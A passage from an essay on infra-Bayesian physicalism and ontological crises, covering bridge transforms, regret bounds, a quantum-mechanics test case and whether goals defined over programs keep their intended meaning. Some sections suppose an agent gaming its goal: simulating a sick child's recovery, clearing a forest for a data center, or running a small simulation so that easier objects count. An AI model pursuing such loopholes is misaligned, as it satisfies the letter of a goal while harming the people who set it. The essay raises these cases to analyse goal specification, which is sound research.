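Under the liberal transform, narrowing a hypothesis never adds possibilities. Under the conservative transform, it can. Ogren gives an example with one physical state and one program, whose possible outputs are 1 and 2. If the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the output, the conservative transform implies that the program isn't running. If the agent becomes certain that the output is 1, the program counts as running, so the narrower hypothesis allows a possibility that the broader one ruled out.

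If an agent wants the program not to run, learning the output would alone raise its loss from 0 to 1, so it might avoid thinking about the program. Ogren sees a benefit in this, since the agent would avoid simulating a suffering person in full detail while planning. It could still use rough rules to narrow down what the person would do, because partial knowledge of an output doesn't make the whole computation manifest.

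The guarantee about more detailed states fails too. With the hidden chip, the agent goes from being certain that C isn't running to being certain that it is, and its loss again rises from 0 to 1. Kosoy and Appel foresaw this in their original article, where they considered keeping only the maximal contributions but rejected it as a shortcut that would spoil the results on refinement and probably harm learning.

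The hidden chip shows that no other definition of the transform could avoid the problem, because it can't have all three of these properties:

- If the physical state records a program's output, the agent is certain that the program is running.
- A refinement never adds possibilities.
- The agent can sometimes be certain that a program isn't running.

The liberal transform gives up certainty that a program isn't running, and the conservative transform gives up the guarantee about refinements.

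It follows from the definitions that the two transforms give every policy the same loss if the loss function obeys the monotonicity principle. The worst case is then always among the maximal contributions, which both transforms contain. Refinements still can't raise the loss when the goal is only to have programs run, since they can do so only if some computations count as bad under the goal.

For those goals, a guarantee that the loss never rises would be undesirable. If a closer look reveals suffering that the old description missed, someone who wants there to be no suffering should think the world is worse than it seemed. The conservative transform lets an agent respond this way. Ogren's counterexample is harder to answer, because nothing outside the agent has changed. The best reply is Kosoy and Appel's earlier one, that a fact the agent has learned is manifest in the agent's memory.

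### Learning which theory is right

These results compare an agent's beliefs before and after a revision. They don't show that the agent will form good beliefs, or that it will act well while it is learning. Learning theorists usually show this with a regret bound, which limits how much worse a learner does than an agent that knew the truth from the start.

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, prove such a bound for a simpler kind of agent with Knightian uncertainty. In each of T rounds, the learner picks an option, and an adversary picks any distribution of outcomes that the true hypothesis allows for that option. If $V^*$ is the best worst-case reward per round for someone who knows the true hypothesis, the regret is

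$$R_T = T V^* - E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t, y_t)\Big]$$

where $r(x_t, y_t)$ is the reward for option $x_t$ and outcome $y_t$. In the chimney example, the electric heater guarantees 5 per evening, or 500 over 100 evenings. A learner that expects to earn 460 has a regret of 40.

Kosoy and Pathak describe a learner whose regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, T, when rewards and hypotheses have a certain linear form. If its regret is 40 after 100 evenings, it will be about 400 after 10,000, so the average per evening falls from 0.4 to about 0.04. The learner runs in polynomial time, but they show that several small generalizations of the problem are NP-hard. Even without physicalism, efficient learning under Knightian uncertainty is possible only in fairly special cases.

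This result doesn't cover physicalist agents. Kosoy and Pathak's learner sees every outcome and can calculate the reward from it, whereas a physicalist agent's loss depends on which programs the universe runs. No one has yet proved a regret bound for physicalist agents, and Ogren calls this the biggest hole in the theory.

Kosoy described to Filan the simplest kind of bound that should be provable. Suppose the agent can find out which universe it is in by performing an experiment, and loses almost nothing by doing so. It should then do about as well as if it had known the answer from the start. The same should hold if the agent can find out a program's output by running the program, and loses nothing by running it.

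### Kosoy's sketch of a learning criterion

Kosoy has argued that agents can't in general learn which physical theory is true, because the world may contain traps, meaning mistakes that can't be undone. For example, an agent can't safely press a button to find out whether it destroys the agent. Kosoy's sketch therefore concentrates on learning about programs, which an agent with enough computing power can study by running them.

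The agent in the sketch has three parts. A Simulator runs programs on request. A Learner chooses which programs to run, studies the results, and writes a program for a Controller. The Controller then runs that program to deal with the outside world. The Learner cannot access outside observations during training.

Let τ be the length of the training phase and $l_\tau$ the resulting loss. In simplified notation, a learning rule μ* succeeds on a hypothesis Θ about programs if

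$$\sum_{\tau<N} E[\,l_\tau \mid \mu^*\,] \;\le\; \sum_{\tau<N}\Big(\min_{\pi} E[\,l_\tau \mid \pi\,] + p_\tau\,\epsilon(\Theta, N)\Big)$$

The minimum is the loss of the best policy for an agent that already knows Θ. The allowance ε(Θ, N) must shrink to zero as N grows, so on average the learner eventually does almost as well as the informed agent. The factor $p_\tau$ is the highest probability, under the agent's beliefs, that the universe contains a copy of the agent that has followed μ* up to τ. Without this factor, an agent could meet the criterion too easily in a world where it is unlikely to exist.

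The criterion also allows for random choices. A learner often has to test programs at random, because an adversary could otherwise make them behave well only in the cases it tests. But if the universe contains enough copies of the agent, some copy will draw a misleading sample, however unlikely such a sample is. Kosoy therefore counts a rule as successful if it is close enough to another rule with a low loss.

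The sketch ignores the side effects of running programs on the Simulator. Even if the agent's goal is for a certain program not to run, running it during training doesn't count against the agent. Kosoy defends this by arguing that we should judge an agent by its decisions, not its thoughts, and notes that unlimited experiments would usually be impossible otherwise. But an agent could then meet the criterion after simulating the suffering its goal was meant to prevent. Ogren suggests a similar exception, limited to a single trusted computer.

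The loss in the sketch depends only on α, so it doesn't yet cover goals that also depend on y, such as the earlier wish about White's forced win. More importantly for an ontological crisis, the agent's prior beliefs about how the physical world depends on programs are fixed in advance. A proof of the bound would show that the agent plans well given those beliefs, but not that it would adopt the right physics.

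## A test case: from classical to quantum physics

De Blanc's example of an ontological crisis was an agent that moves from classical to quantum physics, a case his method can't yet handle. In *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Gergely Szucs (2024) applies Kosoy and Appel's theory to a quantum world. Kosoy raised the question behind the work and contributed several of its main ideas.

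The first difficulty is writing down a physicalist hypothesis, because it is unclear what the physical state x should be. In a classical theory, x can be a complete history of where every atom is at every moment. A quantum theory instead describes the state of the world by a vector of length 1 in a Hilbert space. Physicists can use this vector to calculate the probability of each result of any single measurement, but the theory gives no probability distribution that covers all measurements at once.

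Letting x be the vector is the simplest choice, but it counts too many programs as running. Suppose a robot has a one-in-a-billion chance of seeing a flash. The vector differs very slightly depending on whether the robot would press a button after a flash or do nothing. Any difference is enough under the bridge transform, because two different vectors give distributions over x that don't overlap. The agent would be certain that the universe runs its program with the input "flash", and its decisions would not depend on the one-in-a-billion probability.

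Another choice is the de Broglie–Bohm interpretation, which gives every particle a definite path and so restores a single history. In a later review of Szucs's post, Kosoy objects that an agent's observations would then have to depend only on particle positions, and that the interpretation conflicts with relativity.

### A value for every observable

Szucs lets x list a result for every observable, meaning every measurement that anyone could make on the whole system, including the agent. If the agent follows policy π, the system has the vector $\psi_\pi$, and the probability of result i is given by the Born rule:

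$$P(i \mid \pi) = \lVert P_i\,\psi_\pi \rVert^2$$

Here $P_i$ projects the vector onto the subspace of the Hilbert space for result $i$. The hypothesis requires each observable to have its Born distribution but does not constrain the correlations between observables.

An electron's spin is a simple example of a qubit, a quantum system with two basic states. A vertical measurement gives "up" or "down", and a horizontal one gives "left" or "right". Suppose the spin is in the state

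$$\psi = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\big(|\text{up}\rangle + i\,|\text{down}\rangle\big)$$

The probability of "up" is the squared size of its coefficient, which is 1/2. The state "right" is $(|\text{up}\rangle + |\text{down}\rangle)/\sqrt{2}$, so its probability is $|(1+i)/2|^2$, which is also 1/2. No measurement reveals both values, and quantum theory gives no probability for "up and right". The hypothesis allows any joint distribution of this form, with c anywhere between 0 and 1/2:

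| | Right | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Up | c | 1/2 − c |
| Down | 1/2 − c | c |

A loss of 1 for "up" has an expected value of exactly 0.5. But a loss of 1 for "up and right" or "down and left" has an expected value of 2c, which could be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent uses the worst case, 1.

One reader asked how probabilities could represent interference, which ordinary random processes lack. In this construction, interference changes the vector and so changes the Born probabilities. Kosoy replied that hidden variables can reproduce quantum results, as de Broglie and Bohm's do. Bell's theorem rules out only local hidden variables, and it assumes a single distribution and a single world, neither of which this theory assumes. Kosoy didn't know whether the theory is local.

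### Which runs of the agent's program exist

In Szucs's model, a robot observes its environment, acts, and records its observations and actions on a memory tape, for a fixed number of steps. Γ contains only the robot's possible policies, and the robot has complete Knightian uncertainty about which one it follows. A single vector represents the robot and its environment as they evolve together.

The smallest interesting case has one observation and two actions. The robot measures a qubit that is equally likely to be up or down, then waits or presses a button. Suppose its policy is always to wait. To find out whether the universe runs its program with the input "up", we can compare this policy with one that presses the button after "up" and waits after "down":

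$$\psi_{wait} = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\big(|\text{up, wait}\rangle + |\text{down, wait}\rangle\big)$$

$$\psi_{press} = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\big(|\text{up, press}\rangle + |\text{down, wait}\rangle\big)$$

If the only observable is the robot's memory, the two distributions overlap by 0.5:

| Memory | Always waits | Presses after "up" | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up, wait | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
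| Up, press | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Down, wait | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The highest probability that the program doesn't run with the input "up" is then 0.5. This agrees with the Copenhagen interpretation, in which measurement collapses the vector to a single result.

But x also includes observables that are incompatible with reading the memory, and some of them separate the two policies better. The inner product of the two vectors is 1/2, so the best possible measurement separates them by a total variation distance of $\sqrt{1 - (1/2)^2}$, or 0.866. One of its two results has probability 0.933 under the first policy and 0.067 under the second, and the other result has these probabilities reversed. The overlap is only 0.134. A more detailed physical state can never raise the worst-case loss, so this lower figure is the one to use. Nobody could perform such a measurement on a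 real robot, because the robot would have to stay perfectly isolated from its surroundings, but the hypothesis still includes the result.

The same calculation for "down" also gives 0.134. The probability that the universe runs the program with both inputs is therefore at least 1 − 2 × 0.134 = 0.732, whereas under the Copenhagen interpretation it runs the program with only one input. Szucs so calls the result a form of many-worlds interpretation. Unlike the usual form, in which every branch exists, it gives probabilities for which branches contain a copy of the agent.

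Szucs's first main theorem generalizes this example. Let E be a set of complete histories of observations, and p its Born probability. If q is the highest probability that the universe runs the program on no history in E, then

$$1 - \sqrt{1 - (1-p)^2} \;\le\; q \;\le\; 1 - p$$

In the qubit example, p is 1/2, so the bounds are 0.134 and 0.5, and the true value is the lower bound. For very unlikely events, both bounds are close to 1. If the robot measures 1,000 such qubits, the Born probability of 600 or more "up" results is less than one in a billion, and q is more than 0.9999. An agent that tests quantum mechanics against its own observations should therefore expect the usual statistics. As before, the original bridge transform can't rule out that the universe runs the program on some absurd history, so the theorem concerns only the maximum probability that the universe doesn't.

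Two details are odd. Szucs says that q seems to approach 1 − p as the number of possible actions grows, so in the qubit example it would rise from 0.134 towards 0.5 if the robot had more buttons, even if it never pressed them. The program can also be more likely to run on the first part of a history than on any of its continuations, which Szucs loosely describes as branches "disappearing". Someone who wanted an agent to protect people would need to know what it means for a person's branch to disappear.

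### What losses the agent expects

Szucs starts with an ordinary loss function on histories of observations and actions and converts it into a function of α, as Kosoy and Appel do for selfish agents. The best history on which the universe runs the program then determines the loss.

Suppose "up" has a loss of 0 and "down" has a loss of 1. The Copenhagen expected loss is 0.5. The physicalist agent's loss is 1 only if the program doesn't run with the input "up", so its worst-case expected loss is 0.134. This is lower because the agent takes the minimum loss across its copies. It could therefore prefer this gamble to a certain loss of 0.3, while a Copenhagen agent would choose the certain loss.

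Over many steps the difference usually averages out. Let $L_C(\pi)$ be the Copenhagen expected loss of a policy over T steps, $L_C^*$ the lowest such loss for any policy, and $L_{IBP}(\pi)$ the physicalist loss. The second main theorem is that

$$L_C^* - o(T) \;\le\; L_{IBP}(\pi) \;\le\; L_C(\pi)$$

where o(T) is a quantity that grows more slowly than T. The lower bound requires that each observation fully determine the state of the environment and that the agent be able to get from any state to any other. The best Copenhagen policy is then nearly the best physicalist policy, measured by loss per step, and Szucs proves the converse too.

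The expected losses can still differ greatly if the first "up" or "down" fixes the loss for all later steps, because the physicalist agent keeps giving too much weight to the lucky branch. In the cases Szucs considers, the agent can't influence that first result, so the two theories still agree about which policies are best.

### When the two interpretations disagree

In a thought experiment by the physicist Eugene Wigner, a friend in a sealed laboratory measures a particle, and Wigner then measures the whole laboratory, including the friend. Wigner can choose a measurement whose result would be random if the friend's measurement had made the state collapse, but predictable with certainty if the laboratory evolves as one vector.

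Szucs turns this into a decision problem. For illustration, suppose that if the friend always waits, the loss is 0 when Wigner's result is "plus" and 10 when it is "minus", and that if the friend always presses a button, the loss is 4 either way. A friend who believes in collapse expects a loss of 5 from waiting and presses the button. Without collapse, Wigner is certain to get "plus" if the friend always waits, so waiting leads to no loss and a physicalist friend waits.

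Kosoy considers it an advantage that the theory determines what to do here, since under the Copenhagen interpretation Wigner and the friend can hold contradictory beliefs. One commenter replied that they disagree only about when the collapse happened, and that their measurements are consistent. This is a fair defence of the interpretation as a tool for predicting observations, but the friend still has to decide what to do before Wigner's measurement, and the best action differs between the two accounts.

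### "Translates across ontologies"

A critic commenting on Szucs's post asked whether an agent couldn't do the same with any mathematically precise interpretation, for example by applying infra-Bayesian decision theory to a many-worlds theory with a chosen set of histories M.

Szucs compared two ways of doing this. The agent could have Knightian uncertainty about which history in M is real, and judge a policy by the worst one:

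$$\max_{m \in M} L(m)$$

This ignores the amplitudes (the coefficients in the quantum state), so a one-in-a-billion history could decide everything. The more usual method weights each history by its squared amplitude $|a_m|^2$:

$$\sum_{m \in M} |a_m|^2\, L(m)$$

Szucs objects that somebody has to choose both an ontology and the set M, and that the expected loss depends on the choice. For example, suppose a spin points up, and the loss is 0 for "up" or "left" and 1 for "down" or "right". The expected loss is 0 if the histories describe vertical spin and 0.5 if they describe horizontal spin. Szucs also finds it very questionable to assume that the agent has a loss function on quantum histories at all.

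The critic later said they still didn't understand how the framework "translates across ontologies". They normally thought of ontologies as mutually exclusive possibilities, which a broad enough notion of possibility could include as special cases. Szucs answered that the translation comes from computationalism, because the agent's loss depends on which computations each ontology contains. Infra-Bayesianism only supplies the Knightian uncertainty that this requires.

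The same L(y, α) applies to classical and quantum hypotheses, which answers the question about the goal. An agent that valued a self-adjoint operator, the quantum counterpart of a numerical quantity, would have no such function to carry over. Kosoy points out that if such an agent didn't know quantum mechanics from the start, it would have an ontological crisis when it tried to turn its old values into an operator.

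But the agent's judgments still depend on how the quantum hypothesis is written. Szucs avoids choosing a set of histories by including every observable, and Kosoy calls it natural to leave the correlations open, since quantum mechanics doesn't specify them. A designer who used the vector as the physical state would get different losses from the same goal, even though the two hypotheses make the same predictions for any single measurement.

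### A goal in classical terms

Szucs's theorems concern losses on the agent's own observations and actions. A goal of that kind remains well defined under quantum physics, because its domain doesn't include atoms. The theorems show that a physicalist agent can find its own experiences in a quantum world without a bridge rule. This is an achievement, as Kosoy wasn't sure beforehand that it would work. The theorems don't yet show what happens to a goal about temperature or diamonds.

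For such a goal, Γ would have to include the classical programs that define the valued thing, and the hypothesis would have to connect their outputs to quantum observables. Szucs sketches a richer Γ, with programs that check, for example, whether the eleventh decimal place of a certain quantum probability is 7. With this Γ, the model would no longer need to assume a fixed boundary between agent and environment, but nobody has worked out this version. Szucs also lists translating ordinary loss functions into computational ones as a difficulty for the whole framework, not just for the simple model.

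The results are also unsettled for the conservative bridge transform, because several of the proofs use the monotonicity principle, as Ogren notes in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. The losses here obey that principle, so for a finite set of observables they would be the same under the conservative transform. But Szucs's extension from finite sets to all observables relies on a guarantee that extra detail only narrows the agent's beliefs, and the conservative transform doesn't provide that guarantee. There are no quantum results for the goal that some program, such as a simulation of a suffering patient, should not run.

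A further problem is that a classical program predicts an atom's whole path, but the atom's positions at different times are generally incompatible observables, so the hypothesis doesn't specify how they are correlated. If each of 1,000 positions matches the program's prediction with probability 0.999, the probability that they all match could still be zero as far as the Born rule alone is concerned, because the 0.001 error probabilities add up to 1 if no two errors ever occur in the same case.

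This problem doesn't arise for the robot's own history, because its memory tape records every step and the contents of the whole tape are a single observable with its own Born distribution. Classical goals should therefore be easiest to carry over when they concern things that leave lasting records. A room's temperature affects the walls, the air and anyone in it, so de Blanc's temperature-keeping agent has a good chance of finding what it values in a quantum world. An agent that cared about the path of one isolated atom might find that quantum physics doesn't determine whether the atom took that path.

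## Whether the goal still means what was intended

After adopting quantum physics, the agent might pursue something its designer never wanted, even if its loss function still applies and it can tell which programs the quantum world runs. The loss L(y, α) depends only on what programs output and which facts about them are manifest, so a simulated diamond can lower it as much as a diamond in the ground, even if the designer wanted diamonds in the ground.

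Kosoy told Filan that anyone who adopts the theory commits to treating a thing and a simulation of it as equally valuable. Kosoy accepts this consequence and calls the view behind it computationalism.

### Two worlds and two kinds of furniture

Filan tested this view with two imaginary worlds:

| | Fundamental physics | Physics simulated on a computer | Physics whose programs the universe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
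| World A | Quantum | Classical | Both |
| World B | Classical | Quantum | Both |

If the same facts about programs are manifest in both worlds, then y and α are the same in both. Any loss function L therefore gives both worlds the same loss, even though their physical states differ, because L doesn't depend on those states. Kosoy agreed that a physicalist agent's loss function can't really distinguish the two worlds.

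Filan also asked about a preference that depends on physics. Someone might want chairs if the universe is classical and sofas if it is quantum, perhaps because they care about chairs only as arrangements of classical particles. Kosoy answered that a physicalist agent can't really have this preference.

A designer could try to approximate the intended goal by counting sofas only if the universe runs quantum programs, and chairs only if it runs classical ones. But worlds A and B run both kinds, so chairs and sofas would count in both. If sofas were easier to make, an agent in a purely classical universe could also tamper with the condition by running a small quantum simulation, which would make sofas count.

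The furniture example is whimsical, but people do change their values when they learn what the things they value consist of, as in the earlier example of the heat of chili peppers and fireplaces. A loss function over programs allows for such a change only if the designer foresees the discovery.

### Does the substrate matter?

Kosoy replied that the substrate, meaning whatever carries out the computation, should never have mattered. Kosoy asked Filan whether finding out that the universe consists of strings instead of quarks should change how much someone likes trees and happy people. Kosoy added that the view can be liberating because it removes the puzzle of what distinguishes a simulated thing from a real one.

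The claim that a simulation can satisfy the original goal is most convincing for goals about people and societies. Chalmers argues in *The Virtual and the Real* (2018) that life in a virtual world can have roughly the same sort of value as ordinary life. His *Précis of Reality+* supports this by comparing virtual worlds to a planet that people have made habitable. Settlers' lives there would be roughly as valuable as lives on Earth, and life in a sufficiently complex virtual world would be roughly as valuable as the settlers'. If that is right, an agent that wants a flourishing society and simulates one is still acting on the goal as it was intended.

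The argument assumes the simulated people would be conscious. Chalmers thinks they could be, but he also thinks beings without consciousness have no moral status. If the simulated people were not conscious, the agent's loss would be just as low, even though nobody would be enjoying the society.

The argument also works better for kinds of lives than for particular people. The parents of a sick child want that child to recover. If the loss function describes the child only as a program, the agent can lower its loss by simulating a recovery while the child in the hospital stays ill. Kosoy and Appel's loss functions score the universe by the best history it runs, so the real child's illness wouldn't raise the loss.

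Kosoy's reply about diamonds claims that it doesn't matter what the world turns out to be made of. It also claims that it doesn't matter whether a thing exists in the world or only in a simulation run inside it. A person can agree that a diamond made of strings is still a diamond without agreeing that a diamond simulated on a laptop is one.

Chalmers's main argument for the reality of simulated worlds supports only the claim about what the world consists of. On this argument, photons are whatever plays the role of photons. If we live in a simulation, digital entities play that role, so photons are real digital entities. By the same reasoning, the diamonds in our jewelry would still be diamonds if our world were a simulation. But a simulated diamond on a laptop doesn't play the role of a diamond in our world, because nobody can set it in a ring or cut glass with it.

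Chalmers's theory of virtual objects makes a similar distinction. In this theory, a virtual rose is "virtually red", which is a different property from being red (Declos 2024, *Virtual Properties*). A red thing causes experiences of red under normal conditions for human vision, while a virtually red thing causes them under normal conditions for virtual reality, such as viewing through a headset. A virtual diamond would likewise be virtually hard, so it could scratch virtual glass but not a real window. *The Virtual Isn't Real* denies that virtual things are real, and classifies a holographic tiger as a kind of hologram, not a kind of tiger.

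Some things remain what they are when simulated. Breil's review of Chalmers's book, *It's real. All the way down*, reports that the book treats a virtual library as a real library but says that a real cat has to be flesh and bone. People mostly want information from a library, and a virtual library can provide it. The book also allows that people may come to accept virtual cats as real cats when the technology improves. Breil is wary of adjusting concepts until they fit. An agent whose loss function already counts virtual cats would act on that definition before people had decided whether to accept it.

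Wilderness is a harder case for Kosoy's approach than diamonds. People who want wilderness to exist often want places that nobody made. Even a perfectly accurate simulation of a forest is an artifact, so it can't satisfy them. They could learn that real forests consist of quantum fields and still want the same forests.

An agent that is indifferent between a forest and its simulation will produce whichever lowers its loss using fewer resources. How many resources the simulation takes depends on the theory that defines the forest. Simulating a forest atom by atom would probably take far more than growing one. But if the theory describes only trees, animals and weather, the agent has to simulate only those, and it might do best by clearing the forest to build a data center.

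A designer could make the forest harder to replace with a simulation by choosing a more detailed theory, which would take more computation to simulate. But a real forest is less likely to match a more detailed theory exactly, and a forest that doesn't match may not lower the loss at all. The added detail would therefore make the goal more vulnerable to corrections in physics.

Kosoy and Appel considered what would happen if an AI learned a user's loss function and acted on a computational version of it. They judged that the result would be close to optimal for the user in all probable scenarios, but warned that they could easily have overlooked failures. The failures they discussed came from the monotonicity principle. Their hypothetical user cared about a cellular automaton, and they didn't consider a user who cares whether a forest is a simulation.

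### Twin Earth

A designer who doesn't mind simulated diamonds still has to choose a theory that defines "diamond". Two definitions can pick out the same things in our universe but different things in others. Kosoy and Appel compare this to the Twin Earth thought experiment.

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, imagines Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like Earth. Its lakes and oceans contain a liquid that tastes and quenches thirst like water but has a long and complicated chemical formula, which Putnam abbreviates to XYZ. People on Twin Earth speak English and call this liquid "water".

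In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. A speaker on Earth and a counterpart on Twin Earth could have had exactly the same thoughts and feelings about what they called "water". Putnam holds that the Earth speaker's word nevertheless applied only to H₂O and the counterpart's only to XYZ, although their scientists would have needed about fifty years to discover the difference. He concludes that meanings "just ain't in the head", because what a word applies to depends on the speaker's surroundings as well as the speaker's mind.

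We can imagine a similar case for diamonds, in which another planet has a clear, very hard crystal that contains no carbon. The agent will want more of this crystal if the designer defined diamond by its hardness and sparkle, but not if the designer defined it by its molecular structure. Kosoy and Appel say that neither choice is the single right one and that whether the crystal counts as diamond is a matter of definition.

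The comparison gives this answer less support than it might seem to. On Putnam's account, the speakers of 1750 were already using "water" for one liquid and not the other. They could explain the word by pointing to a glass and saying that water is whatever is the same liquid as this. What makes something the same liquid already had a correct answer, though nobody could have written it down until scientists discovered it.

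Putnam makes the same point about gold. Suppose Archimedes called a piece of some other metal gold because no test of his time could distinguish the two. Putnam thinks Archimedes was wrong. Experiments in which the metal behaved differently from the rest of his gold would have made him doubt that it was gold, and he would have agreed that it wasn't once someone explained that it had a different molecular structure. If Archimedes had written a goal for a gold-collecting agent, he would have had to define gold by the tests he knew. The agent would then have kept collecting the other metal even after chemists learned to tell the two apart, although that metal wasn't what Archimedes meant by "gold".

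However, Putnam leaves some room for choice. Two samples are the same liquid if they agree in their important physical properties, and importance depends on people's interests. If explorers found animals on Mars that looked like tigers but had a silicon-based chemistry, whether to call them tigers would depend on the context. Similarly, an engineer who needs drill bits might accept any crystal that is hard enough, while a diamond collector would not.

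Kosoy and Appel are therefore right that physics alone can't determine the definition. But a designer who gives the collector's agent the engineer's definition has made a mistake, and no later discovery in physics will lead the agent to correct it.

A designer could try to follow Putnam more closely by defining diamond as the same material as the stone in a particular ring. Putnam compares words like "water" to "I" and "now", because what they apply to depends on who uses them and where. A function of y and α can refer to the agent's own program but not directly to a ring, so the designer might identify the ring through the agent's observations of it. The agent would then have to find the ring and its material in whatever model it currently uses, and would face all the difficulties of locating a valued thing in a learned model.

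### Has the crisis only moved?

De Blanc's agent has its crisis when it discovers quantum physics. In Kosoy and Appel's approach, the designer faces much of the same problem earlier, when writing the loss function. The designer has to decide what a diamond is, how closely a real one must match the theory, and whether a simulated one counts. One could object that this moves the crisis earlier without solving it.

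The objection is mostly right about the meaning of the goal, but the designer doesn't take on all of the work. After the discovery, the agent still has to work out which of the classical programs the quantum world runs. Evidence and computation can help with this because it is a question about programs and physics. But the agent can't discover by experiment that its designer chose the wrong definition of diamond.

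Moving the decision still has advantages. Before turning the agent on, the designer can try out a definition, show its consequences to the people it affects, and discard it. A powerful agent may reinterpret its own goal without anyone noticing. The designer also defines the goal only once, so it doesn't lose precision through repeated translation as the corridor goal did.

The disadvantage is that the designer has to fix the definition before the relevant discoveries. In 1750, for example, no designer could have defined water as H₂O. The experiments that overturn a theory often also show what should replace its concepts, but a designer who has already fixed the definition can't use them.

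A designer can hedge by averaging the losses from several definitions of the goal. Suppose the loss gives equal weight to two definitions of diamond, one based on hardness and sparkle and the other on molecular structure. An ordinary diamond meets both definitions, so its loss is 0. The carbon-free crystal meets only the first, so its loss is 0.5. Making neither gives a loss of 1. The agent therefore makes ordinary diamonds where it can and the other crystal where it can't. This helps only if one of the definitions is close to what people meant.

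The designer could also leave the agent uncertain about its loss function, so that it can learn from people after a discovery. Kosoy and Appel list this as a possible extension, but they don't yet know how the bridge transform should handle the extra uncertainty. This approach would let people use what they had learned from the new physics, but it would also move part of the crisis back to the moment of discovery, because the agent would have to interpret people's answers using its new model.

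### Counting only baseline reality

To address a different problem, Kosoy and Appel briefly suggest a loss function that counts only copies in "baseline reality", a term they don't define. A predictor might run the agent's program to find out what the agent would do in a situation that never arises. A selfish physicalist agent treats the simulated experience as its own, so it can suffer a loss from something that happened only in the simulation. A loss function that ignored simulated copies would avoid this.

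A similar rule for diamonds would count only those outside simulations. The most direct way to write this rule is to make the loss also depend on the physical state x, giving L(y, α, x). But the designer would then need a way to find diamonds in the physical states of every hypothesis, and Kosoy and Appel rejected the map ν that would do this.

The designer could try to define baseline reality using programs alone. In practice, Filan's two worlds would probably run slightly different programs, because the outer world's history includes a computer and the simulated history need not include one. The loss function could therefore ignore any history simulated by a computer inside another realized history. In world A, the quantum history includes a computer that simulates the classical one, so the classical diamonds wouldn't count. But the agent would then have to recognize computers under any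 physics it might come to believe, so the designer would again need a general way to interpret unfamiliar physical ontologies.

The rule would also violate the monotonicity principle, since a diamond could stop counting if the universe ran more programs. Under the original bridge transform, the agent can never rule out that a larger world contains a computer simulating ours. If the agent's list of programs includes a simulation of such a world, the worst case is always that no diamond is in baseline reality, so the agent's loss is the same whatever it does. The rule might work under the conservative bridge transform, which lets the agent dismiss a larger world that it has no reason to believe in.

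Even so, the agent might later find evidence that our world is a simulation, and Chalmers argues that we can't know it isn't. *The Virtual Isn't Real* describes base reality as whatever will remain after all machines have stopped. If our world is a simulation, nothing in it will remain, so none of our diamonds would count and the agent would have no reason to make any. The baseline rule would cause a new ontological crisis, which an agent indifferent to substrate would avoid.

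People who learned that they lived in a simulation would probably still prefer the forests around them to forests simulated on their own computers. They want forests to exist at the same level of reality as they do. Chalmers treats the language of a simulated Earth much as Putnam treats the language of Twin Earth, so the inhabitants' word "forest" would apply to the digital forests around them.

A goal that used "forest" in this way would keep its intended meaning whether or not the world was a simulation. But the designer would have to specify, in terms of programs, which level the agent and its users are on. If the outer world and a simulation inside it both run the agent's program with the same observations, the agent exists on both levels, and its program alone doesn't determine which level's forests it should protect.
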